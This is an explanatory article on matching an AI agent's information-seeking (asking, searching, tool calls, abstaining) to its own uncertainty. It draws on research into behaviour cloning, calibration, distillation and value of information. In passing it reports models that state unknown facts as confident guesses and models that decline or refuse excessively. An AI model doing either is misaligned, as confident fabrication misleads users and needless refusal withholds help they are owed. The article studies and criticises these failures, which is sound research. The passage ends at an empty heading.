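# Matching an agent's information-seeking to its own uncertainty

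## What it means to seek information, and what can set the rate

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a task. Some of these actions gather information instead of completing the task. For example, a chatbot can ask what its user meant, and a coding assistant can run a test before it changes a file. When and how often an agent should take such actions is a problem in machine learning, statistics and decision theory. It has become a practical problem because most agents now run on language models, programs that produce text piece by piece and that learned much of their behaviour by imitating human writing.

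Suppose a hospital pharmacist answers questions about doses. She knows the usual doses by heart, so in a hundred recorded consultations she opens the reference book four times. A developer then trains a model on the records. The model learns her phrasing and habits, including opening the book about four times in a hundred, but not everything she knows. Suppose that without the book it would get thirty of the hundred doses wrong. Even if all four lookups fall among those thirty, it still states twenty-six wrong doses as if it knew them.

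Leo Gao described this failure in 2021 in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, using common sense as the example instead of doses. Behaviour cloning trains an agent to give high probability to the actions that a demonstrator took. The demonstrator is the person or model whose recorded behaviour the agent learns to imitate.

### Seeking acts and their costs

A seeking act is any step an agent takes to get outside information or judgement before it commits itself. The agent can ask the user, search documents or the web, call a tool such as a calculator, or hand the decision to a person or another system, which researchers call deferral. Abstention, or declining to answer, brings in no information or judgement, but it is included here because it is an alternative to seeking when answering now looks risky.

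Asking a question takes the user's time. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to check context, files and the web before asking the user. (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).) Someone who asks about popular colleges in Rochester, for example, should get a list for Rochester, New York, and an offer to switch if they meant another Rochester. A wrong guess there takes one more message to correct, whereas a wrong guess about who should receive a bank transfer does much more harm.

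*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that tool calls bring fees and delay, which add up when an agent decides dozens of times in a session whether to make one. Irrelevant search results may also mislead the model. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally raised accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining unanswerable ones. Deferring to an expert takes up the expert's time and keeps someone waiting.

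Under OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, an agent that declines a question it would have got right does worse than one that answers it correctly with a caveat. From best to worst, the outcomes are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, likewise counts excessive abstention as a failure.

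### Two standards for how often to seek

An agent can set its rate of seeking information by how often the demonstrator sought it in similar cases, or by its own uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to be wrong on this case if it acts now. The right rate also depends on the stakes and the drawbacks of seeking. Decision theory combines uncertainty with these factors through the value of information, which is how much learning something first is expected to improve a decision.

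The two standards are guaranteed to agree only if the agent and demonstrator know the same things and face the same downsides. Knowing the same amount is not enough, because a model that knew ninety-six of the hundred doses, but a different ninety-six from the pharmacist's, could look up the right number of doses but the wrong ones.

How often people seek information depends on the time and effort it takes as well as on what they don't know, so their seeking is an imperfect sign of their uncertainty. *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014), a systematic review, reports an average of 0.57 questions per patient seen. Clinicians pursued about half of their questions (51%) and found answers to 78% of those they pursued. They dropped questions mainly because they lacked time or doubted that a useful answer existed. On these averages, a hundred patients give rise to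 57 questions and about 29 attempts to answer one. An agent that copied this rate of attempts would search as rarely as a doctor in a busy clinic, although a search may take it only seconds. A log of the attempts would also omit the 28 times a doctor was unsure and moved on, and an agent learning from the log would mistake those for confidence.

### Which stages of training are imitation

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the stages in which developers typically train a language model. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to raise the sum of the log probabilities it assigns to the tokens that actually came next. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a much smaller, curated set of instructions paired with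 good responses.

Pretraining and fine-tuning both use next-token prediction, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) notes, so both are imitation. The demonstrators in pretraining are all the people who wrote the text, and in fine-tuning they are the people or models that wrote the sample responses. If demonstrators asked a question in 4 out of 100 situations that the model cannot tell apart, the model gets the best logarithmic score by giving a question a probability of 4%. The score does not account for the model's own chance of being wrong. Gao also counts prompting a pretrained model to behave like an agent as cloning, because the prompt draws on everything in the pretraining text that resembles a demonstration.

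In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces a response and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may come from people's judgements, from a second model that predicts those judgements, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs. A wrong guess can lose reward whether or not a demonstrator would have known the answer, which is why Gao expected reinforcement learning to push an agent towards confidence that fits its own abilities. But this depends on the reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, whose answer probabilities matched its accuracy less well after training on human feedback, possibly because the reward models in such training favour confident responses. A model that has been through all three stages therefore has a mixture of copied and rewarded habits,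 and finding out how much of its information-seeking comes from each takes experiments.

### What an agent can be missing

An agent may lack a fact about the world, such as the current population of Paraguay, which a search will usually supply. It may also lack a fact about what the user wants. A user who asks for the Giants' roster could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Tokyo. Unless earlier conversation makes it clear, only the user can tell the agent which team they mean.

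In the remaining kind of gap, the agent has the facts it needs but cannot reliably compute what follows from them. The Model Spec gives the example of an MD5 hash, a string of characters that a public procedure derives from any text. A model may have memorised the hash of "hello", which appears all over the web, but the hash of "gremlin" does not, so a model without a tool will probably get it wrong. Gao makes the same point with a calculator that costs a little to use. An agent with worse mental arithmetic than its demonstrator should use the calculator more often, even when the two have the same information. Sun and colleagues divide this gap into calculations too large to do reliably, such as multiplication in the trillions, and procedures too long to trace without error, such as finding a free slot across ten or more meetings.

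Different gaps need different remedies, and models can confuse them. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave six models 650 cases in which the problem was a missing document, an ambiguous request or the model's limited ability. Each model had to choose between searching, asking the user and reasoning step by step. The best, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly 55% of the time. Llama-3-70B managed 41%, barely above the 38% it would have scored by asking the user every time, which is close to what it did. It recognised 97% of the ambiguous requests but only 2% of the cases where its own ability was the limit. Most of these models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. But the mistake matters at any level of ability, because asking the user a question when the model should have done a calculation takes up the user's time without resolving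 the uncertainty.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced by information, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and cannot. For example, suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, but nobody has looked to see which. The sensible forecast for the next toss of either coin is 50% heads. One glance at the trick coin would show how it will land, but no amount of looking at the fair coin would improve the forecast.

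A common formula measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of an even bet. It splits the total into aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain if one knew the coin's true bias, and epistemic uncertainty, which learning the bias would remove. Both coins have a total of one bit, but it is all aleatoric for the fair coin and all epistemic for the trick coin. An agent that tracked only the total would be equally inclined to inspect either coin.

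These terms are not fully settled. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), who argue in *Position* for rethinking uncertainty in language-model agents, use a case equivalent to the trick coin to show that two schools reach opposite conclusions. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how far the remaining hypotheses disagree call it maximal, while those who count the remaining hypotheses call it close to nil. For agents, the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on which actions are available. The uncertainty in an ambiguous request is irreducible for a program that must answer at once, but reducible if the program can ask for clarification. The label therefore matters less for deciding whether to seek information than whether any action available to the agent would improve its odds.

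### Calibration and discrimination

To match its information-seeking to its own uncertainty, an agent needs some signal of that uncertainty, usually a confidence between 0 and 100%. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes two ways such a signal can be good. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual frequency of being right, so 75% of the answers given with 75% confidence should be correct. Discrimination, which the paper calls metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the signal does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it separates right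 from wrong answers perfectly.

Imagine three agents that each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| Agent | Confidence on its seven right answers | Confidence on its three wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all seven | 70% on all three | Yes | 0.5 |
| Boastful | 99% on all seven | 95% on all three | No: average 97.8%, accuracy 70% | 1 |
| Sorting | 100% on five, 40% on two | 40% on all three | Yes | 0.86 |

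Suppose each agent looks up an answer whenever its confidence is below 80%. The flat agent looks up all ten answers and the boastful agent none. The sorting agent looks up five, which catches its three errors but includes two needless searches. With a threshold of 97%, the boastful agent looks up exactly its three errors. No threshold helps the flat agent, because it would look up either every answer or none.

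*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) illustrates the flat agent's problem with a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right on 90% of them. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to trust. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a more extreme version of the boastful agent, with 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Poor calibration is thus easier to repair than confidence that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The repair still requires answers already marked right or wrong, from cases like those the agent will meet, to establish that the boastful agent's threshold should be 97%.

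### Rate and allocation

The rate of seeking is how often an agent seeks information, and the allocation of seeking is which cases it seeks on. An agent over-seeks when it seeks in cases where doing so isn't worthwhile, and under-seeks when it fails to seek in cases where doing so is worthwhile. The same agent can do both, in different cases.

Rates are much easier to observe than allocation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on a study by the AI company Anthropic, reports that on complex tasks the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. That is encouraging if the worry is an agent that never asks, but the comparison doesn't show whether the agent allocated its questions well, asking the ones it needed to ask.

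A model can search about as often as it needs to and still search on the wrong questions. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define tool necessity separately for each model, since a weaker model may be unable to answer a question that a stronger one answers from memory. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if any of the ten answers was wrong. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, needed a search for 228 of 817 factual questions. Given a search tool, it made a call on 220, but only 98 of those were questions where it needed one. It searched needlessly on the other 122 and failed to search on 130 where it needed to. If it had chosen 220 questions at random, it would have covered about 61 of the 228.

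## Why copying a demonstrator gives the wrong rate

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* explains that a clone that knows less than its demonstrator asks too rarely and guesses instead, while one that knows more collects information it doesn't need.

### Too few questions and too many

Suppose the pharmacist can see her customers, but the written records don't show whether a customer is an adult or a child. For one medicine, 70% of customers are adults, who need 500 mg, and 30% are children, who need 250 mg. She never asks about age because she can see it. Her clone can't see it, but it never asks either because no record contains the question. It learns to answer "500 mg" 70% of the time and "250 mg" 30% of the time, regardless of the customer's age, and so gets 42% of customers wrong. It would get 30% wrong if it gave everyone the adult dose, and none wrong if it asked whether the customer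 was an adult or a child.

In general, a perfect clone takes an action with probability

clone(action | visible) = Σ P(hidden | visible) × demonstrator(action | visible, hidden)

where the sum runs over every value that the hidden information could have. Gao points out that drawing an action from this formula amounts to two steps. The clone draws a value for the hidden fact from its own beliefs, and then it acts as the demonstrator would after observing that value. In effect it rolls a die, gets "adult", and says "500 mg" in the tone of someone who has looked at the customer.

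Gao worries most that the failure is silent. People rely on a great deal that nobody writes down, so a developer who tries to record everything the demonstrator knew may omit something, and the clone will give no sign that it is missing.

Suppose the clone knows a dose that the pharmacist always looks up. It looks the dose up too, because she did. If she would still get the dose wrong after looking, a faithful clone makes the same mistake despite knowing the right dose. Gao considers this the less dangerous direction of error, though it wastes resources and may lead developers to underestimate what the model knows. One clone can err in both directions if its demonstrator knows more than it does about some subjects and less about others.

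The calculator example shows that filling in the records would not always help. The numbers 347 and 86 are both in view and determine their product, 29,842, so no context is missing. But a clone that can't multiply reliably, and uses the calculator only as often as a more numerate demonstrator did, is in the same position as one that can't see the customer.

### The average of everything the teacher might do

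In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), Weihs, Jain and colleagues proved the averaging formula for agents that see only part of their surroundings. They call the difference between the teacher's policy and the one the student learns the "imitation gap".

Cloning minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(a), where p(a) is the probability the student gives to the action a that the teacher took. If several situations look identical to the student, it must use one set of probabilities for all of them. If the teacher takes action a with frequency q(a) across those situations, the student's loss there is −Σ q(a) log p(a), which is smallest when p equals q. So even a perfectly trained student learns the teacher's average behaviour across those situations, and more records of the same kind won't change that.

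A student that averages its teacher's actions can do very badly, as the Poisoned Doors game shows. In the four-door version, door 1 opens with a code that never changes and gives a reward of 1. The other doors open freely. One of them gives 2 and the other two give −2, and the good door changes at random from round to round. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it at once, so it never demonstrates opening door 1. The student doesn't know which door is good, and learns to open doors 2, 3 and 4 a third of the time each. Its expected reward is (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or −2/3 per round, when it could have had 1 by working out the code. With N doors, the expected reward is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which approaches −2 as N grows.

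In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has to find a goal at one end, but it can see only a short way. The sensible plan is to walk in one direction until the end comes into view, and to turn back if the goal isn't there. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it, so half its demonstrations go left and half go right. The student therefore picks left or right at random at every step until it sees an end. If the ends are ten steps away and the student can see one step ahead, the sensible plan would bring an end into view after nine steps, while the random walk takes 81 on average.

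Weihs and colleagues propose imitating the teacher only where the student could in principle reproduce what the teacher does. They train an auxiliary policy to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations alone. The student learns mainly by imitation where this policy predicts well and mainly from reward where it predicts badly. The method beat pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on a set of simulated tasks. In Poisoned Doors, imitation followed by reinforcement learning does worse than reinforcement learning alone, because the student must first unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

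However, the remedy covers only one of Gao's two directions. A student that knows more than its teacher can still predict the teacher's needless lookups, so the method would keep training the student to copy them.

### Learning what the demonstrator wanted

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, deal with the missing behaviour differently. In one of their examples, gold lies behind one of two doors and a tiger behind the other. The gold is worth 10, the tiger costs 100, and listening at the doors costs 1. An expert who knows where the tiger is never listens. Its imitator opens a door at random and expects (10 − 100)/2 = −45. An agent that listens first, if its hearing is perfect, gets 10 − 1 = 9. (These figures leave out a discount for delay.)

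The method uses the demonstrations to infer what the expert was trying to achieve, then computes the best behaviour for an agent that doesn't know what the expert knew. The demonstrations show that gold is good and tigers are bad, but not how large the penalty for listening is, because nobody in them listens. The designer has to supply that penalty as a prior, an assumption made before seeing data. The method also needs a simulator and a distribution over the possible hidden facts, which are easy to provide for two doors but much harder for an assistant that could be asked anything.

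Differences in ability cause a related problem, which Paul Christiano describes in *Against mimicry*. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot can knock the pile over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person sometimes fails but never succeeds slowly. An agent is in a similar position if it can reach the right answer only through a search its demonstrator never made. Christiano concludes that direct imitation has no principled fix here, and that falling back on maximising some score is a sensible response.

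### Mistaking a guess for evidence

A guess can also corrupt the clone's later beliefs. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who has been told the prize's location always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their results.

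If the model only watches the expert, its inference is correct. Before the expert moves, it assigns each box a probability of 1/2 of containing the prize. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prize is there as (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

Now the model plays by itself, without being given the arrangement. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and the choice becomes part of the history it uses to predict what comes next. In every recording, the person who opened box 1 knew the prize was there. The model applies the same calculation to its own choice, so it predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it has picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

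The solution is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, a change made from outside the process that produced the recordings. The model picked box 1 with no information about where the prize was, so its choice was equally likely whichever box held the prize and is not evidence of the prize's location. The factors of 1 and 0 in the calculation therefore become equal and cancel, and the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 1/2, as does the probability of winning it. The contents of the box, once opened, still count as evidence in the normal way.

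The pharmacist's clone can develop the same delusion. Once it has written "500 mg", its own text reads like that of a pharmacist who saw an adult. If the customer then asks about a second medicine, the clone may continue with adult doses and be more confident in them, although it has no new evidence that the customer is an adult.

Intervention corrects the model's belief but doesn't make it ask a question. If it chooses boxes by cloning, it still opens one at random even when it knows its chances are 1/2. This can work well in repeated play. Ortega and colleagues show that an agent that acts on a random draw from its beliefs, and learns only from the results, will under broad conditions come to behave like the expert. But an agent that gives a customer the wrong dose doesn't get repeated tries.

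### Could a clone work out what its demonstrator knew?

Under the averaging formula, the problem disappears if the visible context reveals the hidden information, because there is nothing left to average over. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations often reveal it. For example, a long conversation may make it obvious that the customer is a child.

Context may also show how knowledgeable the demonstrator was, since web text comes from both experts and beginners, who write differently. Suppose half the records come from a specialist who looks things up 5% of the time and half from a trainee who does so 60% of the time. A clone that can't tell them apart looks things up 32.5% of the time. A clone that can tell them apart copies whichever one the context resembles, so a developer could prompt it to behave like the trainee. It would then search more often, but for the things trainees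 don't know, because no demonstrator in the mixture has the model's own gaps.

A clone might do better if it learned to look things up when it is uncertain. Obscure facts tend to be obscure to everybody, so if the clone has some internal signal of its own uncertainty, that signal would help it predict when the demonstrator will look something up. Training could then teach it to look things up in response to the signal. It would do so in roughly the right cases, but training would still set the threshold so that it looks things up as often as the demonstrator does.

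No one seems to have directly tested whether language models infer a demonstrator's knowledge in this way, or whether mixing demonstrators improves their information-seeking. The nearest evidence is in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, 2023). Agents trained purely by imitation learned to experiment first and then pursue their goal, even with sets of variables they had not met in training. Language models also generalised such strategies from a prompt with a few examples of experimentation and explanations. So imitation can teach a general habit of seeking information. But these demonstrations included experiments, which a demonstrator who already knows the answer leaves out.

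### Do people seek when they are unsure?

A clone can learn the rule "seek when unsure" only if people follow it. Laboratory studies suggest that they do, but that they respond to how sure they feel, which may differ from how likely they are to be right.

Kobe Desender's group separated confidence from accuracy in a 2018 experiment. People were equally accurate in two conditions, but they sought more information in the one where they were less confident. A follow-up, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), analysed fifteen people who judged whether eight coloured shapes were redder or bluer on average. A correct final answer won 5 points and an error lost 5. Before giving their final answer, participants could give up 1 point to see an easier version, which was worthwhile if it raised their chance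 of being right by more than ten percentage points. For each participant, the researchers trained a classifier to tell high from low confidence in recordings of brain activity. On other trials, the same classifier predicted better than chance whether that participant would choose to see the easier version. The analysis used only trials on which the first judgement was correct, so differences in accuracy could not explain the result.

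People seek more information when they are less confident, even when their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review, describes a study in which French participants judged whether news headlines on contentious topics were true. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, but the less sure they were, the more willing they were to pay a small fee to find out. This link tends to be weaker in more dogmatic people.

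Learning a little about a subject can make people seek less information. In an experiment in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people diagnosed diseases after receiving no background knowledge, a little, or a lot. Those who had received a little asked for more information 15 percentage points less often than those with none, and 22 points less often than those with a lot. Familiarity also affects what people seek information about. Participants in *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour* chose to find out more about faces they had already studied than about new ones, although they presumably knew less about the new ones.

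Human records therefore contain a usable pattern, since people seek more information as their confidence falls, but they also reflect misplaced confidence. An agent cloned from the slightly trained diagnosticians would learn to seek the least information, because that group knew just enough to feel sure.

### Training a model to state what it does not know

Researchers have studied how language models answer questions more than how they seek information. A sample response may contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining, and fine-tuning on that response rewards the model for stating facts it doesn't know. Training on the records likewise rewards the pharmacist's clone for naming a dose without seeing the customer. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, more often when it answers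 questions from memory.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, extended this to ordinary instruction data. They started with the base version of Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, and 3,468 prompts with responses written by volunteers. A second model split each response into claims and wrote five questions to probe each factual claim. The base model answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one. About 79% of factual claims counted as known. The second model then rewrote the responses without the unknown claims, or turned them into refusals if too little was left.

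The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on the original responses and another on the rewritten ones, and asked each for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

These totals imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The biographies that the retrained model wrote contained about ten supported claims each, the same as before, so the lost true information was about the people it declined to describe. According to Becker and colleagues, the ordinary model had made things up about almost all of these people. The retrained model was less selective on a broader set of topics, where it also refused to describe some well-known subjects.

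Rewriting changes several things at once, including how many refusals the model sees in training. A further experiment held that number fixed. Every version of the training data had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The versions differed only in the share of factual claims in the answers that were known.

| Known claims in training answers | Supported claims in biographies | Refusals out of 500 |
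|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

All three versions of the model were trained on 302 examples of declining. The version whose other examples stayed within its knowledge declined 214 times, while the version whose other examples lay outside its knowledge declined four times. Training on answers with unknown facts had nearly eliminated the effect of the refusal examples. Half as many unknown claims reduced declining almost as much, so a developer who removed only some of them might see little benefit. The test covers one small model and one dataset, and the answers made up entirely of unknown claims were also somewhat shorter.

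Fine-tuning may instead interfere with facts the model already had, an explanation Becker and colleagues attribute to a 2026 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. This could explain some of the false claims, but it explains the refusals less well, since a model that has forgotten more should have more reason to decline.

The result supports the part of Gao's argument about confident guessing. It doesn't test the part about seeking, because these models had no search tool and no user to question, so they could only answer or decline. A model that has learned to decline might search if given a search tool, or it might keep declining. Becker and colleagues list tool use among the settings that still need testing.

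### When the teacher has seen the answer

Some experiments come closer to testing the imitation gap directly by varying what the demonstrator knows while holding the student fixed. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve mathematics problems with and without a correct solution in view. They counted ten words that often mark doubt or checking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The model used these words an average of 182.5 times per response without the solution and 8.8 times with it.

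They then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other. Training on the responses written without help lowered its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on the responses written with the solution in view cut the score to 20.2%. The teacher and the student were the same model, so the difference came from whether the teacher had seen the solution. When it had, the student learned to write as if it had seen the solution too. The helped responses were also about a sixth as long, so these scores alone don't show how much of the drop came from expressing less doubt and how much from spending less time working.

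*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) reports a similar effect in a text game in which an agent has to find and use objects around a house. The teacher, GPT-4o, could see where everything was and corrected the mistakes of its student, a small Llama model. The researchers wrote five versions of the teacher's instructions, ranging from allowing almost no use of this knowledge to allowing free use. After one round of training, the most restrained teacher's student succeeded in 73% of games, the middle one's in 91%, and the least restrained one's in 5%.

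The middle teacher turned its knowledge into advice that the student could follow without having that knowledge, for example that kettles are often found on stove burners. The least restrained teacher justified its moves by the object's actual location, which the student could not know. A knowledgeable demonstrator can therefore show a good way to search, provided it acts out the search that the student will need.

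### Do models copy a teacher's rate of tool calls?

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for questions to users, which would vary how much the teacher knows about what the user wants and count the student's questions. But several groups have compared how students and teachers use tools, mostly in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the recorded behaviour of a larger one.

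In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on successful searches by a 32-billion-parameter model. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from more than one document. The smaller model knows less than its teacher, so it should search more.

| Model | Searches per question | Score on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 1.72 | 42.3 |
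| Small model, ordinary distillation | 1.89 | 47.9 |
| Small model, trained to search always | 2.47 | 57.6 |
| Large teacher | 3.02 | 60.3 |

After ordinary distillation, the student searched far too little, and people who examined its failures attributed them mainly to insufficient search and made-up facts. But its search rate had moved only about an eighth of the way from its old value to the teacher's, so copying the teacher's rate exactly would have been an improvement. Part of the shortfall existed before training, when the small model already guessed answers and struggled to format tool calls.

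The choice of examples may explain some of the rest. The researchers kept only trajectories (step-by-step records) in which the teacher did well. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) reports that a teacher's failed trajectories on such tasks are about three times as long as its successful ones. If that holds here, discarding the failures removes many of the cases that took the most searching.

To train the better student in the table, the researchers kept only trajectories in which the teacher consistently searched for facts instead of recalling them. The student used its tool more because the remaining demonstrations did not rely on knowledge that it lacked.

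A student can also use tools too much. In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to copy how a larger model handled images. The teacher could judge by eye where a small object was and crop the picture to it. The student cropped on 54% to 74% of questions across three tests, but it could not locate objects well enough to crop in the right place. It had a separate detector that could have found the object, but never used it to guide a crop. On V*, a test of finding small details, its accuracy fell from 77.5% before training to 59.7%. Another student, trained on steps whose results helped models of its own size, scored 77.0% while cropping less often and using the detector on about a third of questions, so counting tool calls alone would have been a misleading way to compare the two.

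Software agents copy their teachers imperfectly. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter student trained on its work. The student used every type of action that the teacher did, but its successful runs shared only about 20% of the teacher's tool signatures, and it spread its actions over a narrower range. Such students most reliably inherit the teacher's types of action. How often they use each type depends on their earlier habits as well as on the teacher. The averaging formula describes a perfect clone, so for these students it predicts the direction of the error better than its size.

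Some developers now consider the gap between the teacher's knowledge and the student's when choosing demonstrations. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as its teacher partly because it has less knowledge of some subjects than the leading models. Those models often narrow the possible answers to a handful from memory and search only to confirm them, so their demonstrations are little help to a student that lacks the same knowledge.

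Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, kept strong teachers and changed the questions. They asked the teacher about each person, place or thing, and built questions only around those it reported as unfamiliar. All three teachers made more tool calls on these questions, by 3% to 39%. Students trained on the resulting trajectories scored 6 to 8 percentage points higher on a set of hard web-search questions than students trained on the same number of unfiltered trajectories. The study doesn't report how often the students searched, so they may have learned to search more, to search better, or both.

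## How much seeking is worth its cost

An agent can use decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, to decide how often to seek information without relying on anyone else's habits. It first works out the value of acting now, which is the average result of the best action given its present beliefs. Then it works out the result of the best action given each answer it might receive, and averages these results according to how likely each answer is. The value of information is the amount by which this average exceeds the value of acting now, and the agent should seek information when that amount is greater than the cost of getting it.

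Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated this quantity in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961. Ronald Howard followed in 1966 with information value theory, which *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes as concerned with the economic advantage of reducing one's uncertainties. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first published in 1991) explains that Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, recommended a test only if the test's value exceeded its cost.

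### Acting now or asking first

Suppose an online shop's support agent answers customers' questions about appliances. A right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs 4. The agent can ask a product specialist, who always knows the answer and whose time costs half a point. If the agent's confidence in its best answer is p, answering now is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

After asking, the agent will be right and score 1, so the value of information is 1 − (5p − 4), or 5(1 − p). The 5 is the difference between a right and a wrong answer, and 1 − p is the chance of being wrong. This value exceeds the half point that asking costs when p is below 0.9. More generally, if the answer is sure to be correct, the agent should ask when

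p < 1 − cost / (gain if right + loss if wrong)

An experienced employee who is 95% confident would gain only 0.25 points from asking a specialist, which is less than the 0.5-point deduction for asking, so she should answer on her own. A model trained on her records might be only 60% confident about the same question. It would gain 2 points from asking, or 1.5 after the deduction, so it should ask even though she was right not to.

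The same agent will be surer of some answers than others. Suppose its confidence is 0.98 in half its cases, 0.8 in 30% and 0.5 in the remaining 20%. Suppose also that its confidence matches its accuracy, an assumption examined in the next section.

| Confidence | Share of cases | Score if it answers now | Score if it asks first | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
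| 0.8 | 30% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20% | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The agent should therefore ask in the half of cases where its confidence is 0.8 or 0.5. If its demonstrator asked in 5% of cases, and nothing the agent can see indicates which ones, a clone of the demonstrator asks at random.

| Policy | Gain per case over never asking |
|---|---|
| Ask in the right half | 0.55 |
| Ask every time | 0.35 |
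| Ask in a random half | 0.175 |
| Ask in 5%, all with confidence 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Ask in a random 5% | 0.0175 |

The clone gets about 3% of the available gain. It would get 18% if it placed its few questions perfectly, and 32% if it asked at the right rate but at random. It needs both the right rate and the right placement to get the rest.

These figures assume that the agent must answer. If it can decline for a score of zero, it has less to gain from asking. At a confidence of 0.5, guessing is worth −1.5 and asking is worth 0.5, so asking gains 2.0 over guessing but only 0.5 over declining.

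Heckerman and colleagues set the confidence threshold for acting rather than holding back at C/(C + B), where C is the loss from acting wrongly and B is the gain from acting rightly. Here C is 4 and B is 1, so the threshold is 0.8. Because asking the specialist deducts only half a point, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.9, and it never needs to decline. If asking deducted more than 1 point, the agent should never ask, and should answer when its confidence is above 0.8 and decline when it is below.

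When declining carries no penalty, it also matters more which cases the agent asks about. Asking in the right half then gains 0.25 per case, ten times as much as asking in a random half. In practice declining does carry a penalty, because the customer leaves without an answer, so the gain from asking at a confidence of 0.5 is usually between 0.5 and 2.0.

### When free information can hurt

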